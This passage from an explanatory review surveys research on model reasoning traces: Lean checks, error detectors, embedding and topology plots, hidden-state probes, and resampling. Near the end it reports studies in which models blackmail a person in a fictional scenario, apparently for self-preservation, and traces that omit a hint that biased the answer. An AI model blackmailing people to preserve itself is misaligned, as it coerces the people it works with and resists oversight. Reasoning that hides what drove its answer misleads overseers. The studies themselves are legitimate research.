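*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often such mistakes occur. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as valid code, but only 57.7% also passed a meaning check by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. Showing the agent Lean's error messages produced much more valid code, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the meaning check.

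Newer models make far fewer of these errors. One judge accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review classified only four of their 54 rejected translations as real errors.

Translating a proof into Lean can also hide a false step. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs one step at a time. Experts found that its translations misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system silently corrected a student's mistake because the code would not compile otherwise, so Lean checked a step the student had not written.

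### An example at very large scale

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the work took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That averages about 48,000 tokens per message, so the work was made up of many shorter pieces rather than one unbroken chain.

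GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the code is public, so anyone can repeat the check.

The Lean check shows that the finished proof is valid, but it was done too late to show what kept the agents on course for 88 hours. The unreleased model, the number of agents and the mathematicians' direction may all have contributed, and the result does not show which of them made the system succeed. The agents also used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed, according to Scientific American. Separating these influences would require repeating the work with one of them removed.

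### False alarms, lost work and delay

Even rare false alarms add up over a long trace. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 87% of flawless 100-step traces at least once. A false alarm that leads the model to repeat a calculation wastes a little time, but one that clears the context may delete correct work.

Setting Halo's threshold involves a trade-off. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 56.8% of problems with the threshold at 5. With the threshold at 2, it solved 53.5%, a drop Li and colleagues attribute to resets that interrupted valid reasoning. With the threshold at 8, it solved 51.9%, because resets came too late.

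| Check | Main risk | Extra tokens or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Halo's uncertainty score | A reset deletes correct work or keeps a false summary | 29% more tokens than a plain chain |
| Hidden-state detector | False alarms and missed early errors | Almost none |
| Revision guided by step scores | The checker shares the writer's blind spots | Nearly eight times the cost of a majority vote |
| Running code | The program solves the wrong problem | Time to write and run the program |
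| Proof checker | The formal statement has the wrong meaning | 17 hours after 88 hours of work on Navier–Stokes |

Running a cheap detector on every step and calling an expensive external checker only after an alarm can save money. If the detector flagged a fifth of the steps, this would avoid four-fifths of the checks. But if it found only a third of early errors, the other two-thirds would go unchecked. It makes more sense to always run the external check on steps that much of the later argument depends on, such as the list of primes in the earlier example.

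## What do plots of reasoning steps in embedding space show?

Plots of reasoning steps in embedding space mainly show which steps are similar in wording and topic. Chen and colleagues use one to argue that self-reflection folds a trace back on itself, much as hydrogen bonds fold a protein. But a step that repeats an earlier mistake can lie as close to the mistake as a step that corrects it. Other studies have predicted correctness from the positions of steps with some success, although these predictions may depend more on subject matter or difficulty than on logic.

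### From sentences to points

An encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. Texts with similar content tend to get nearby points, and a group of points that lie close together is a cluster. Researchers measure closeness by ordinary straight-line distance or by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings a and b:

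cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

Similar content does not mean the same conclusion. In the primes example, the model could have returned to its false claim about 91 in either of these ways:

- "Let me check 91 again. It is divisible by 7, so it is not prime."
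- "Let me check 91 again. It is not divisible by 7, so it is prime."

The two checks contain the same words, with only "not" in a different place. An encoder will probably place them close to each other and to the original claim, even though one corrects the error and the other confirms it.

### How t-SNE draws a plot

Nobody can look at a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers often use a method called t-SNE to squeeze the points into two or three. For each point i, it turns the distances to all other points into probabilities that sum to 1:

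p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j. Near neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get almost none. The method chooses σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity.

The program then averages the two directions to get one value pᵢⱼ for each pair. It computes a matching value qᵢⱼ from the positions in the plot and moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). This sum increases a lot when close neighbours are placed far apart but changes very little when the gap between distant points changes, so t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than large distances.

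Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, demonstrated the consequences with simple synthetic data. Two clusters looked about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. In a set of three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another, but at some perplexities all three looked equally far apart. At very low perplexity, random points in 100 dimensions appeared to form distinct clusters.

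A plot can also make weak clusters look strong, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels out of the fraction above. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so distances between clusters are three times those within them. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, which differ by only 4%. t-SNE produces the same plots for both datasets.

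Any plotting method causes some distortion. Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that a flat plot of many random points on a high-dimensional sphere will almost certainly put nearly every point close to another that was not close to it on the sphere. Embeddings of reasoning steps are not random points, so the theorem does not establish how misleading a particular plot is, but it does mean that closeness in a plot needs checking against the original distances.

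### The folding measurements

Chen and colleagues applied t-SNE to traces from gpt-oss-120b. According to their appendix, they encoded each step with Qwen3-8B, averaging the second-to-last layer's hidden states over the step's tokens, but the plot's caption lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the encoder. In either case, the points show how a Qwen model encodes the finished text, not what gpt-oss-120b computed while writing it. The published three-dimensional plot omits points the researchers considered irrelevant to each behaviour, so readers cannot judge from it how typical the pattern is.

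To measure folding, they calculated the distance from each reflection to the nearest earlier step, not counting the one immediately before it:

r = min ‖h_new − h_earlier‖,

where h is a step's embedding. A reflection counts as a return if r is below

α = 0.02 × (largest distance − smallest distance),

with both distances taken over all pairs of points in the trace. By this test, 81.72% of reflections returned to an earlier cluster. The paper also reports that 72.56% of deep-reasoning steps stayed within a distance of 3, while groups were generally more than 5.6 apart. Branching steps moved further, with an average length of 5.32 in the t-SNE plot.

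The threshold α depends on the most distant points. If the distances in a trace range from 0 to 50, α is 1. One unrelated sentence 100 away from another step would raise α to 2. A reflection 1.5 away from an earlier step would then count as a return to that step, even though the distance between them is unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the first two percentages use distances between the original embeddings or distances in the t-SNE plot. The appendix defines them on the original embeddings, but also says that the researchers scaled α to reduce variability in the t-SNE output. If they measured distances in the plot, the percentages rely on distances that t-SNE distorts.

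As written, the condition for deep reasoning also excludes steps that stay in the same cluster, even though these stay as near as possible. It requires d < g < 3, where d is the distance moved and g is the distance between the old and new clusters, and g is zero when the cluster doesn't change. The figure for branching is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives no average length for other kinds of step. If the average branching step (5.32) and the usual distance between clusters (5.6) are on the same scale, the step is shorter than that distance, which fits poorly with the claim that branching connects distant clusters.

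Chen and colleagues later measured the volume of the smallest ball that contains all the steps. Compared with a baseline, the volume was 22% smaller after training that emphasised deep reasoning, and it rose from 23.95 to 29.22 with more exploration. It fell from 35.2 to 31.2 after reflection. The ball's radius changed by only about 8%, 7% and 4% respectively. The measurements also come from t-SNE space, where sizes are unreliable, and one outlying step can determine the ball's size. The researchers acknowledge that they can visualise the geometry only approximately.

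### Testing whether reflection folds a trace

A return rate of 81.72% means little without the rate for other steps, because the chance of finding some earlier step nearby rises as a trace gets longer. If each earlier step independently had a 2% chance of lying within the threshold, a new step of any kind would have an 18% chance of at least one match after ten earlier steps and an 82% chance after 84. Reasoning models do more of their checking towards the end of a trace, so reflections could have a high return rate simply because they come late.

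The nearest earlier step may not be the one the model is reviewing, either. Models often write several sentences like "Wait, let me double-check that", and their embeddings will lie close together. Such a reflection would count as a return even if the nearest earlier step were only another reflection.

Part of the result is also built into the labels. The labelling model's instructions describe self-reflection as "tracing back to previous logical nodes", so steps that refer to earlier material are more likely to get this label. Those steps are also more likely to lie near that material in embedding space.

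Chen and colleagues report none of the following comparisons, each of which could weaken the folding account:

| Comparison | Result that would weaken the account |
|---|---|
| Routine, deep-reasoning and branching steps | They return about as often as reflections |
| The same steps in shuffled order | Reflections return just as often |
| Paraphrases of the same reflections | The return rate falls although the checks are the same |
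| Steps of similar length at similar positions | The difference between reflections and other steps disappears |
| Different encoders | The return rate changes greatly |

Matching for length matters because a step's embedding is an average over its tokens. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, so long steps may lie closer together regardless of their role. Shuffling is a practical test. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applied it to models' internal states and found that the pattern it had identified depended on the true order.

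Even if reflections passed all these tests, this would show only that they return to earlier topics. To test whether they constrain drift, researchers would have to compare reflections that correct an error with reflections that confirm it. If both kinds return to earlier topics equally often, folding cannot explain why only some traces recover.

### Counting components and loops

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of points and can work directly in the original space, which avoids the distortions of t-SNE. A program joins any two points within a distance ε of each other, then gradually increases ε. It fills in a triangle whenever three points are all joined to each other.

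Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four separate components while ε is below 1. When ε reaches 1, the sides appear and join the points into one component with one loop. At about 1.41, the diagonals appear too, and the triangles fill the loop. The loop is "born" at 1 and "dies" at 1.41, so its lifetime is 0.41. Features with long lifetimes are called persistent, and researchers usually treat very short-lived ones as noise.

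If the embedded reasoning steps form many components, they fall into separate groups of similar content. A loop means that the steps surround an empty region. This may happen because the model moved through several topics and came back to the first, or it may be a coincidence.

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is a reasoning model. They compared ordinary chains with two methods that use an outside program to organise the reasoning as a tree or a graph. The table gives some of their results, with average counts of components and loops.

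| Model and questions | Method | Accuracy (%) | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | Chain | 67.0 | 2.05 | 0.08 |
| | Tree | 75.5 | 3.60 | 0.27 |
| | Graph | 79.0 | 5.20 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, competition mathematics | Chain | 47.5 | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| | Tree | 61.7 | 3.49 | 0.25 |
| | Graph | 65.7 | 4.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, general knowledge | Chain | 54.5 | 3.06 | 0.04 |
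| | Tree | 51.7 | 4.03 | 0.27 |
| | Graph | 52.9 | 4.50 | 0.36 |

In most comparisons, methods with more components and loops were more accurate. But on general knowledge, GPT-3.5-turbo was most accurate with the simplest shape. The paper interprets a large number of components as a sign of fragmented, poorer reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics results.

The comparison between methods has a more basic flaw. Before counting anything, the researchers added information about position to each step's embedding, using a different encoding for each method. Steps in a chain received values that vary smoothly with their order, which tends to arrange them along a curve. Steps in a tree received values for their depth and branch, and steps in a graph received values calculated from the graph's connections. Some of the extra loops in the graphs may therefore come from the encoding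 rather than the text.

The paper's small worked example has the same difficulty. A model compares studying, exercising and relaxing as plans for a free day, then recommends a mixture. The analysis finds one loop, which the paper interprets as the model weighing the three options. But half of each distance between steps came from their assigned places in a tree, so the loop does not show that the sentences' meanings alone form this shape.

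Li and colleagues found that, within each method, the number of components and loops correlated positively with accuracy when they analysed everything the model had explored, but negatively when they analysed only the final path to the answer. They interpret this to mean that good reasoning explores widely and then converges. But measures based on loops predicted accuracy less well than token count or running time, so the topology may add little to a simple measure of effort. They also caution that a persistent loop need not be meaningful.

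### Comparing traces with expert solutions

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight reasoning models on AIME problems. They scored each trace by how well its steps matched those of an expert's solution, using a method biologists developed to align genetic sequences. Topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in these scores on average, while simpler graph measures, such as the number of loops along the path, explained 6.4%. Adjusted for the number of features, the figures were 11.2% and 3.2%.

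The scores measure good reasoning imperfectly because the alignment used the same embeddings as the topology. A correct but unusual solution could score badly, and a false step worded much like the expert's could score well. Part of the correlation may come from the shared encoder.

Tan and colleagues note that changing the encoder, the way the text is divided or the distance measure can create or remove loops in the diagrams, even when the logic stays the same. They advise against treating the diagrams as faithful maps of the reasoning.

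### Topology without an encoder

One response to this problem is to use words as the points. Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, join two words when they appear in the same sentence, and fill in a triangle when three appear together. They add the sentences in order, using time in place of distance. Suppose the first sentence of a proof contains "odd" and "square", the second "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder". The three words now form a loop. If a fourth sentence uses all three, it fills the loop, which is consistent with the idea that a good argument brings together concepts it has introduced separately.

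The researchers add up the lifetimes of all the loops and divide by the average total for 200 shuffled versions of the text. A value below 1 means a simpler shape than chance would produce. The typical value was 0.54 for mathematics books, 0.67 for philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories. In 126 of 135 pairs of mathematics papers, the paper written by people had a lower value than the one written by OpenAI's models. Writing style could explain this as well as reasoning could.

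Kapulkin and Kershaw also analysed the first 100 sentences of traces by 48 open-weight models on problems from the 2026 AIME. More capable models tended to have simpler traces, with a rank correlation of −0.44. This seems to conflict with the finding that richer shapes go with higher accuracy, but the two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues included all the options a program made a model explore, while Kapulkin and Kershaw compared the opening sections of single traces across models and corrected for chance.

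Removing the encoder makes a loop easier to interpret, but the method still doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, because a sentence that calls 91 prime can connect the same words as one that denies it. Kapulkin and Kershaw describe the link between good reasoning and simple topology as a statistical tendency, not a test of whether an individual text is correct.

### Estimating confidence from closeness to an answer

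Embeddings can still be useful without a theory of what their shape means. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, used them to estimate whether an answer to a multiple-choice question was right. They needed only the text of the trace, so the method also works with commercial models whose internal states are hidden. It has four steps:

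1. Give the model a question without the answer options, and collect four traces.
2. Cut each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words and embed them.
3. Embed the answer options, and measure the cosine distance from the second-to-last window to each option, averaged over the four traces.
4. Choose the nearest option and convert the distances into a confidence score.

The score for the chosen option c is

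exp(βD_c) / Σⱼ exp(βDⱼ),

where Dⱼ is the distance to option j, and the researchers estimate β from other questions. Suppose that the distances are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40, and β is −25, about what they found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The nearest option then gets a score of 69%.

The table gives the selective AUC, which measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). The last column uses a different measure, the average distance between one window and the next. MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

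| Questions | Model | Closeness to an option | Movement between windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| MedQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The paper describes its score as measuring a trajectory's convergence on an answer, but the score uses only one window near the end of each trace. How far the trace moved from one window to the next predicted very little. The successful signal is therefore closeness to an answer, a much simpler property than the shape of the whole trace.

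Boubnovski Martell and colleagues ran several of the controls missing from the folding study. Adjusting for trace length changed the AUC by at most 0.008, so length does not explain the result. With the E5 encoder, the geometric score's advantage over voting shrank, and it disappeared on GPQA-Diamond with Gemini. The relationship also reversed in the last window of the trace on GPQA-Diamond, where closer options were less likely to be right. The researchers attribute this to the model restating the answer it has settled on, whether or not it is correct.

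The source of the candidate answers mattered even more. Replacing the official options with the model's own short answers lowered the AUC on GPQA-Diamond to 0.44 for Gemini and 0.32 for Claude. Embeddings of the ends of the traces did no better than chance. The score apparently needs an outside set of possible answers for comparison, which most real questions do not come with.

The method also handles confident mistakes poorly. If every trace moves towards the same wrong option, the distance is small and the score is high, just as when every trace moves towards the right one. The scores were often higher when the right answer was not considered in any trace than when it was considered in at least one but the method chose another. With Llama 3.3 70B, which got a third of the GPQA-Diamond questions right, the AUC was 0.54.

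### Prediction and structure

A feature of these plots can predict correct answers without causing them. As with trace length, easy questions may explain part of the link, because they can produce both simpler shapes and right answers. A trace may also lie near the right option because it uses the same technical terms, even if the argument connecting those terms is faulty.

The order of steps may not be necessary for prediction. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning chains and had models extract the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, shuffling did not change the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-V3.1. If shuffled lines still reveal the answer, a score based on embeddings could work without measuring how one step follows from another.

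Researchers could edit reasoning traces to test whether the plots reflect logic or wording. In one copy of the primes example, they could reword every step without changing any inference. In another, they could move a single "not" so that the check confirms the error. If the geometry represents the structure of the reasoning, it should stay almost the same in the first copy and change clearly in the second. An encoder that groups texts by wording and topic would probably produce the opposite result.

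## Do a model's internal states reveal more than its text?

A model's internal states can show what kind of step it is taking and how hard a problem is, often more reliably than simple counts of its words. But a signal researchers can read from these states may play no part in producing the answer. The best evidence about what affects an answer comes from experiments that change part of the reasoning trace, or the states themselves, and let the model continue.

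### The path a model takes while it writes

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers. As the model writes, the hidden states at one layer form a path of points, h₀, h₁, …, h_T.

This differs from the plots in embedding space, where an encoder processes each finished step. Given only "83 + 89 + 91 + 97 = 360", an encoder produces the same embedding whatever came before. The hidden states of the model that generated the line also depend on the earlier statement that 91 is prime.

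The only random part of generation is the choice of token, so a model given the same text computes the same hidden states again. These states depend only on the text and the model's parameters, so they are not a separate memory. They are useful because they show what the model has computed from the text, which a reader may find hard to infer.

### Longer paths look less direct

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, describe a path by its directness:

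D = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖.

D is the distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. A walker who goes 3 km east and then 4 km north has travelled 7 km but is only 5 km from the start, so D is about 0.71.

Directness tends to fall with length even if nothing else changes. After n equal steps in random directions, a walker is typically about √n steps from the start, so its directness D is about 1/√n. That gives 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Models write more on hard problems, so their paths will look less direct on those problems even if the models work in the same way.

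To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line that predicts each model's directness from the logarithm of its trace length. They then tested whether the remainder, meaning how much more or less direct a path was than expected for its length, varied with difficulty. They compared six reasoning models with matched models that had only ordinary instruction training. They used 500 problems per domain and measured each problem's difficulty by how often 32 models solved it. The table gives the median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

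| Problems | Reasoning models | Matched ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The corrected data suggest that reasoning on hard programming problems wanders less than its length would predict. Without the correction, the figure for reasoning models on programming was −0.73, which would suggest that reasoning wanders more on hard problems.

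The two groups differ clearly only in programming, where reasoning training also improved ability most. On mathematics, four of the six reasoning models had slightly lower estimated ability than their ordinary counterparts. The difference in programming may therefore arise partly because reasoning models are better able to make progress on a problem at all. Consistent with this, their correlation was only +0.10 for wrong programming attempts, compared with +0.40 for correct ones.

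The result also depends on the method used to correct for length. A correction based on 1/√length gave nearly the same results as the main one. Using logarithms of both directness and length gave results unrelated to the main ones, and comparing only traces of similar length gave partly opposite results (a rank correlation of −0.62 with the main ones). The gap between the two groups in programming remained under all four methods, but its size varied.

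Gjølbye and colleagues also had three small language models label the sentences in the programming traces. In the four models distilled from R1, the link between difficulty and directness was associated with more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt. In Phi-4-Reasoning, it was associated with verification instead. The researchers call this analysis "descriptive rather than causal", because the labels and the paths come from the same traces.

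Other measures of shape have the same problem with length. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct traces make more progress and turn less erratically than wrong ones. It defines progress as the distance from start to finish divided by the number of tokens. A path that ends 50 units from its start therefore scores 0.05 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.01 if it has 5,000. Wrong traces are often longer, so their lower progress may partly reflect their length.

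In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) counted the dimensions needed to capture most of the variation in the path of a model's internal states. This count distinguished easy from hard mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.90–0.96. But 50 points can span at most 49 dimensions, so longer paths can score higher simply because they have more points. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a nearly identical measure for length, its median correlation with difficulty in the reasoning models fell from 0.65 to 0.18 on programming problems.

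### Model size, kinds of step and switching states

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on more than 25,000 chains of thought. In law, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, while in mathematics it was 501 for both. Anderson calls the drop in law "crystallization" and argues that larger models follow more standard routes through legal problems.

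Three of these four cases have the same value, which suggests that the method may have reached a ceiling. If so, it could not detect a change in mathematics. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size.

Anderson also found that successive moves along a path point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation in how models reason. However, points scattered independently around a fixed centre would give −0.5, because a move away from the centre is usually followed by a move back. The result may mainly show that hidden states vary a lot from one token to the next.

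In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied individual reasoning steps instead of whole paths. They used GPT-5 to label each stretch of text with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing or calculating. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the model's hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's average AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier based on word counts and 0.718 for one based only on position in the trace.

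The result shows that hidden states organise the information in the text in a way that a simple classifier can use, while word counts lose some of it. It does not show that the states contained more than the text, because GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading the text. Context also mattered, because the state of a step's first token matched the step's label less well when the researchers stopped that token from attending to the previous 30 tokens.

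The probe identified the kind of step almost as well when the step contained a factual error (0.955) as when it did not (0.971). It would probably still classify the false deduction that 91 is prime as a deduction. Detecting the error requires a probe trained on examples of errors, like the detectors that monitor a trace during generation.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* compares four reasoning models with their base models. It takes the hidden state at the end of each sentence and fits a statistical model that switches between a few modes, each with its own rule for how the hidden state changes from one sentence to the next. The paper reports that transitions between modes are more differentiated in the reasoning models, meaning that their probabilities are further from uniform.

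This measure adds little new information. Suppose there are K states and the model stays in its current one with probability p. If staying is the only move with a probability above 1/K, the distance from uniform is exactly p − 1/K, regardless of how the remaining probability is split among the other moves. The last column below shows p − 1/K calculated from the paper's averages, with the base model before the arrow and the reasoning model after it.

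| Model pair | States in use | Chance of staying | Reported distance from uniform | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

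The formula reproduces the reported values almost perfectly. Reasoning training was associated with more states in the smaller Qwen models and longer stays in each state in the Llama model, but these numbers do not show that it created preferred routes between states. Persistence, the property in the paper's title, did not rise in every pair. Reasoning models write longer traces, and more data can justify fitting a model with more states, so length may contribute to the state counts here as well.

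In all the studies, hidden states reflected the kind of work the model was doing. Anderson and Gjølbye et al. both found larger differences between models in programming than in mathematics, although one study compared models of different sizes and the other compared models with different training.

### Attention scores as energy

Chen and colleagues also use internal measurements to support their molecular account. When a model processes token i, it gives each earlier token j a score sᵢⱼ. The attention weights are

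αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

They define energy as Eᵢⱼ = −sᵢⱼ, which gives

αᵢⱼ = exp(−Eᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(−Eᵢₗ).

This has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives low-energy states a higher probability, but only the notation has changed. If a model chooses between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, they get weights of 73% and 27%. Rewriting the scores as energies of −2 and −1 gives the same weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the energy has no physical meaning.

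Comparing average energies between steps can also suggest a difference in attention where there is none. For example, adding 5 to every score for a given token lowers every energy by 5 but leaves the token's attention weights unchanged.

The paper proves a theorem that deep reasoning has the lowest average energy, followed by reflection and then branching. The proof places deep reasoning at distance 1 from the current token, reflection at d_R and branching at d_E, with 1 < d_R < d_E, and assumes that the average score falls with distance. If the average scores are 3 at distance 1, 2 at distance 10 and 1 at distance 50, the energies are −3, −2 and −1, matching the theorem's order. If reflection were at distance 50 and branching at distance 10, branching would have lower energy than reflection.

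The ordering therefore follows from the assigned distances, the only property of the behaviours that the proof uses. These distances also fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' own description of reflection as a long-range link.

Their measurements don't settle the question either, because they use different pairs of steps for each behaviour. They measured attention to the step immediately before for deep reasoning, and to the earlier step with the nearest embedding for reflection. For branching, the appendix describes attention from the previous step to the branching step, which is impossible as worded because the model had not yet written the branching step. Differences in distance or similarity between the steps could produce the reported ordering. A fairer test would measure attention at the same distances for all three behaviours.

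### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can decode a property that has no effect on the answer. It may detect from the hidden states that a word problem is about trains, even if the model would do the same calculation for buses. To find out whether a property matters, researchers have to change it and check whether the answer changes.

Gjølbye and colleagues tried this on problem difficulty in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters. A probe explained 21.5% of the variation in difficulty between programming problems. They then removed the directions it relied on from the recorded states, until a new probe explained only 1.2%. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

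That test is weaker than it looks. It used three rounds of removal, each of which normally deletes one direction out of 3,584. Removing so few directions would hardly change the distances along a path, whatever the model used them for. The removal also took place after the model had finished writing.

A second test shifted the hidden state along the difficulty direction at each step of generation, using nine settings from −3 to +3 standard deviations. Larger shifts did not steadily change the correlation or the length of the reasoning, and shifts in random directions had similar effects. This is better evidence that the model does not use this direction to control its reasoning, although it may represent difficulty in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

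Changing a model's hidden states can change its answers. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* reports that shifting base models' states towards the patterns of their reasoning counterparts improved performance on problems the base models had consistently failed. Scores on such problems can only rise, so the informative comparison is with random shifts of the same strength.

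### Resampling from a chosen step

Researchers can also test the text itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in place, then compared the two sets of final answers. They counted only replacement sentences with a different meaning, since a paraphrase would show little about whether the original mattered. The importance of a sentence is

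Σₐ p(a) log[p(a) / q(a)],

where p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence and q(a) is the share with it.

Suppose that without the claim that 91 is prime, 60% of continuations in the primes example end in "yes", the correct answer, and 40% end in "no". With the claim, 5% end in "yes" and 95% in "no". The claim's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. Now suppose we cut the later line that adds the four numbers to get 360, and the shares stay at 5% and 95% because the model does the sum again. That line has an importance of zero, even though the answer depends on the sum.

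Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces from a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters, using ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that led the model to backtrack, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most, but an earlier plan had already made many of those calculations likely.

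They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later tokens. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that compute attention weights, focused on a few sentences, and the focus a sentence received had a correlation of 0.22 with its influence. Attention therefore only weakly indicates which steps affect the rest of a trace, which is another reason to be cautious about attention energy.

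Deleting a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled the reasoning until the content stayed out of the rest of the trace. In a fictional scenario where AI models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves, sentences expressing self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them changed the outcome very little (an importance of about 0.001–0.003). Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the outcome.

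A trace can therefore include a reason that has little influence on the decision. But the experiment does not rule out self-preservation as an influence, because a tendency in the model's parameters could affect its plans without appearing in any sentence of the trace.

Macar and colleagues also found that text inserted into a model's reasoning can have less effect than text the model wrote itself. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail barely changed how often it occurred. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that insert errors into a trace, as Tsui's did, may likewise underestimate how much a model's own errors influence it.

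### What a trace can leave out

A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each, they took one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

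They then cut each trace after every sentence, placed the first part after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

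The gradual increase is not conclusive by itself, because B usually becomes more likely over the course of a trace that ends in B, with or without a hint. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reach the same wrong answer would show how much of the increase comes from the hint. The drop in "Wait" is more direct evidence, since it comes from comparing traces with and without hints.

In these traces, the hint influenced the text even though no sentence revealed the hint. A reader who checked each step separately might find nothing wrong, but resampling could show that the trace as a whole pushed the model towards B. Models can also answer some problems without writing any reasoning. Researchers then have no steps to resample, so they have to study the hidden states or change the question.
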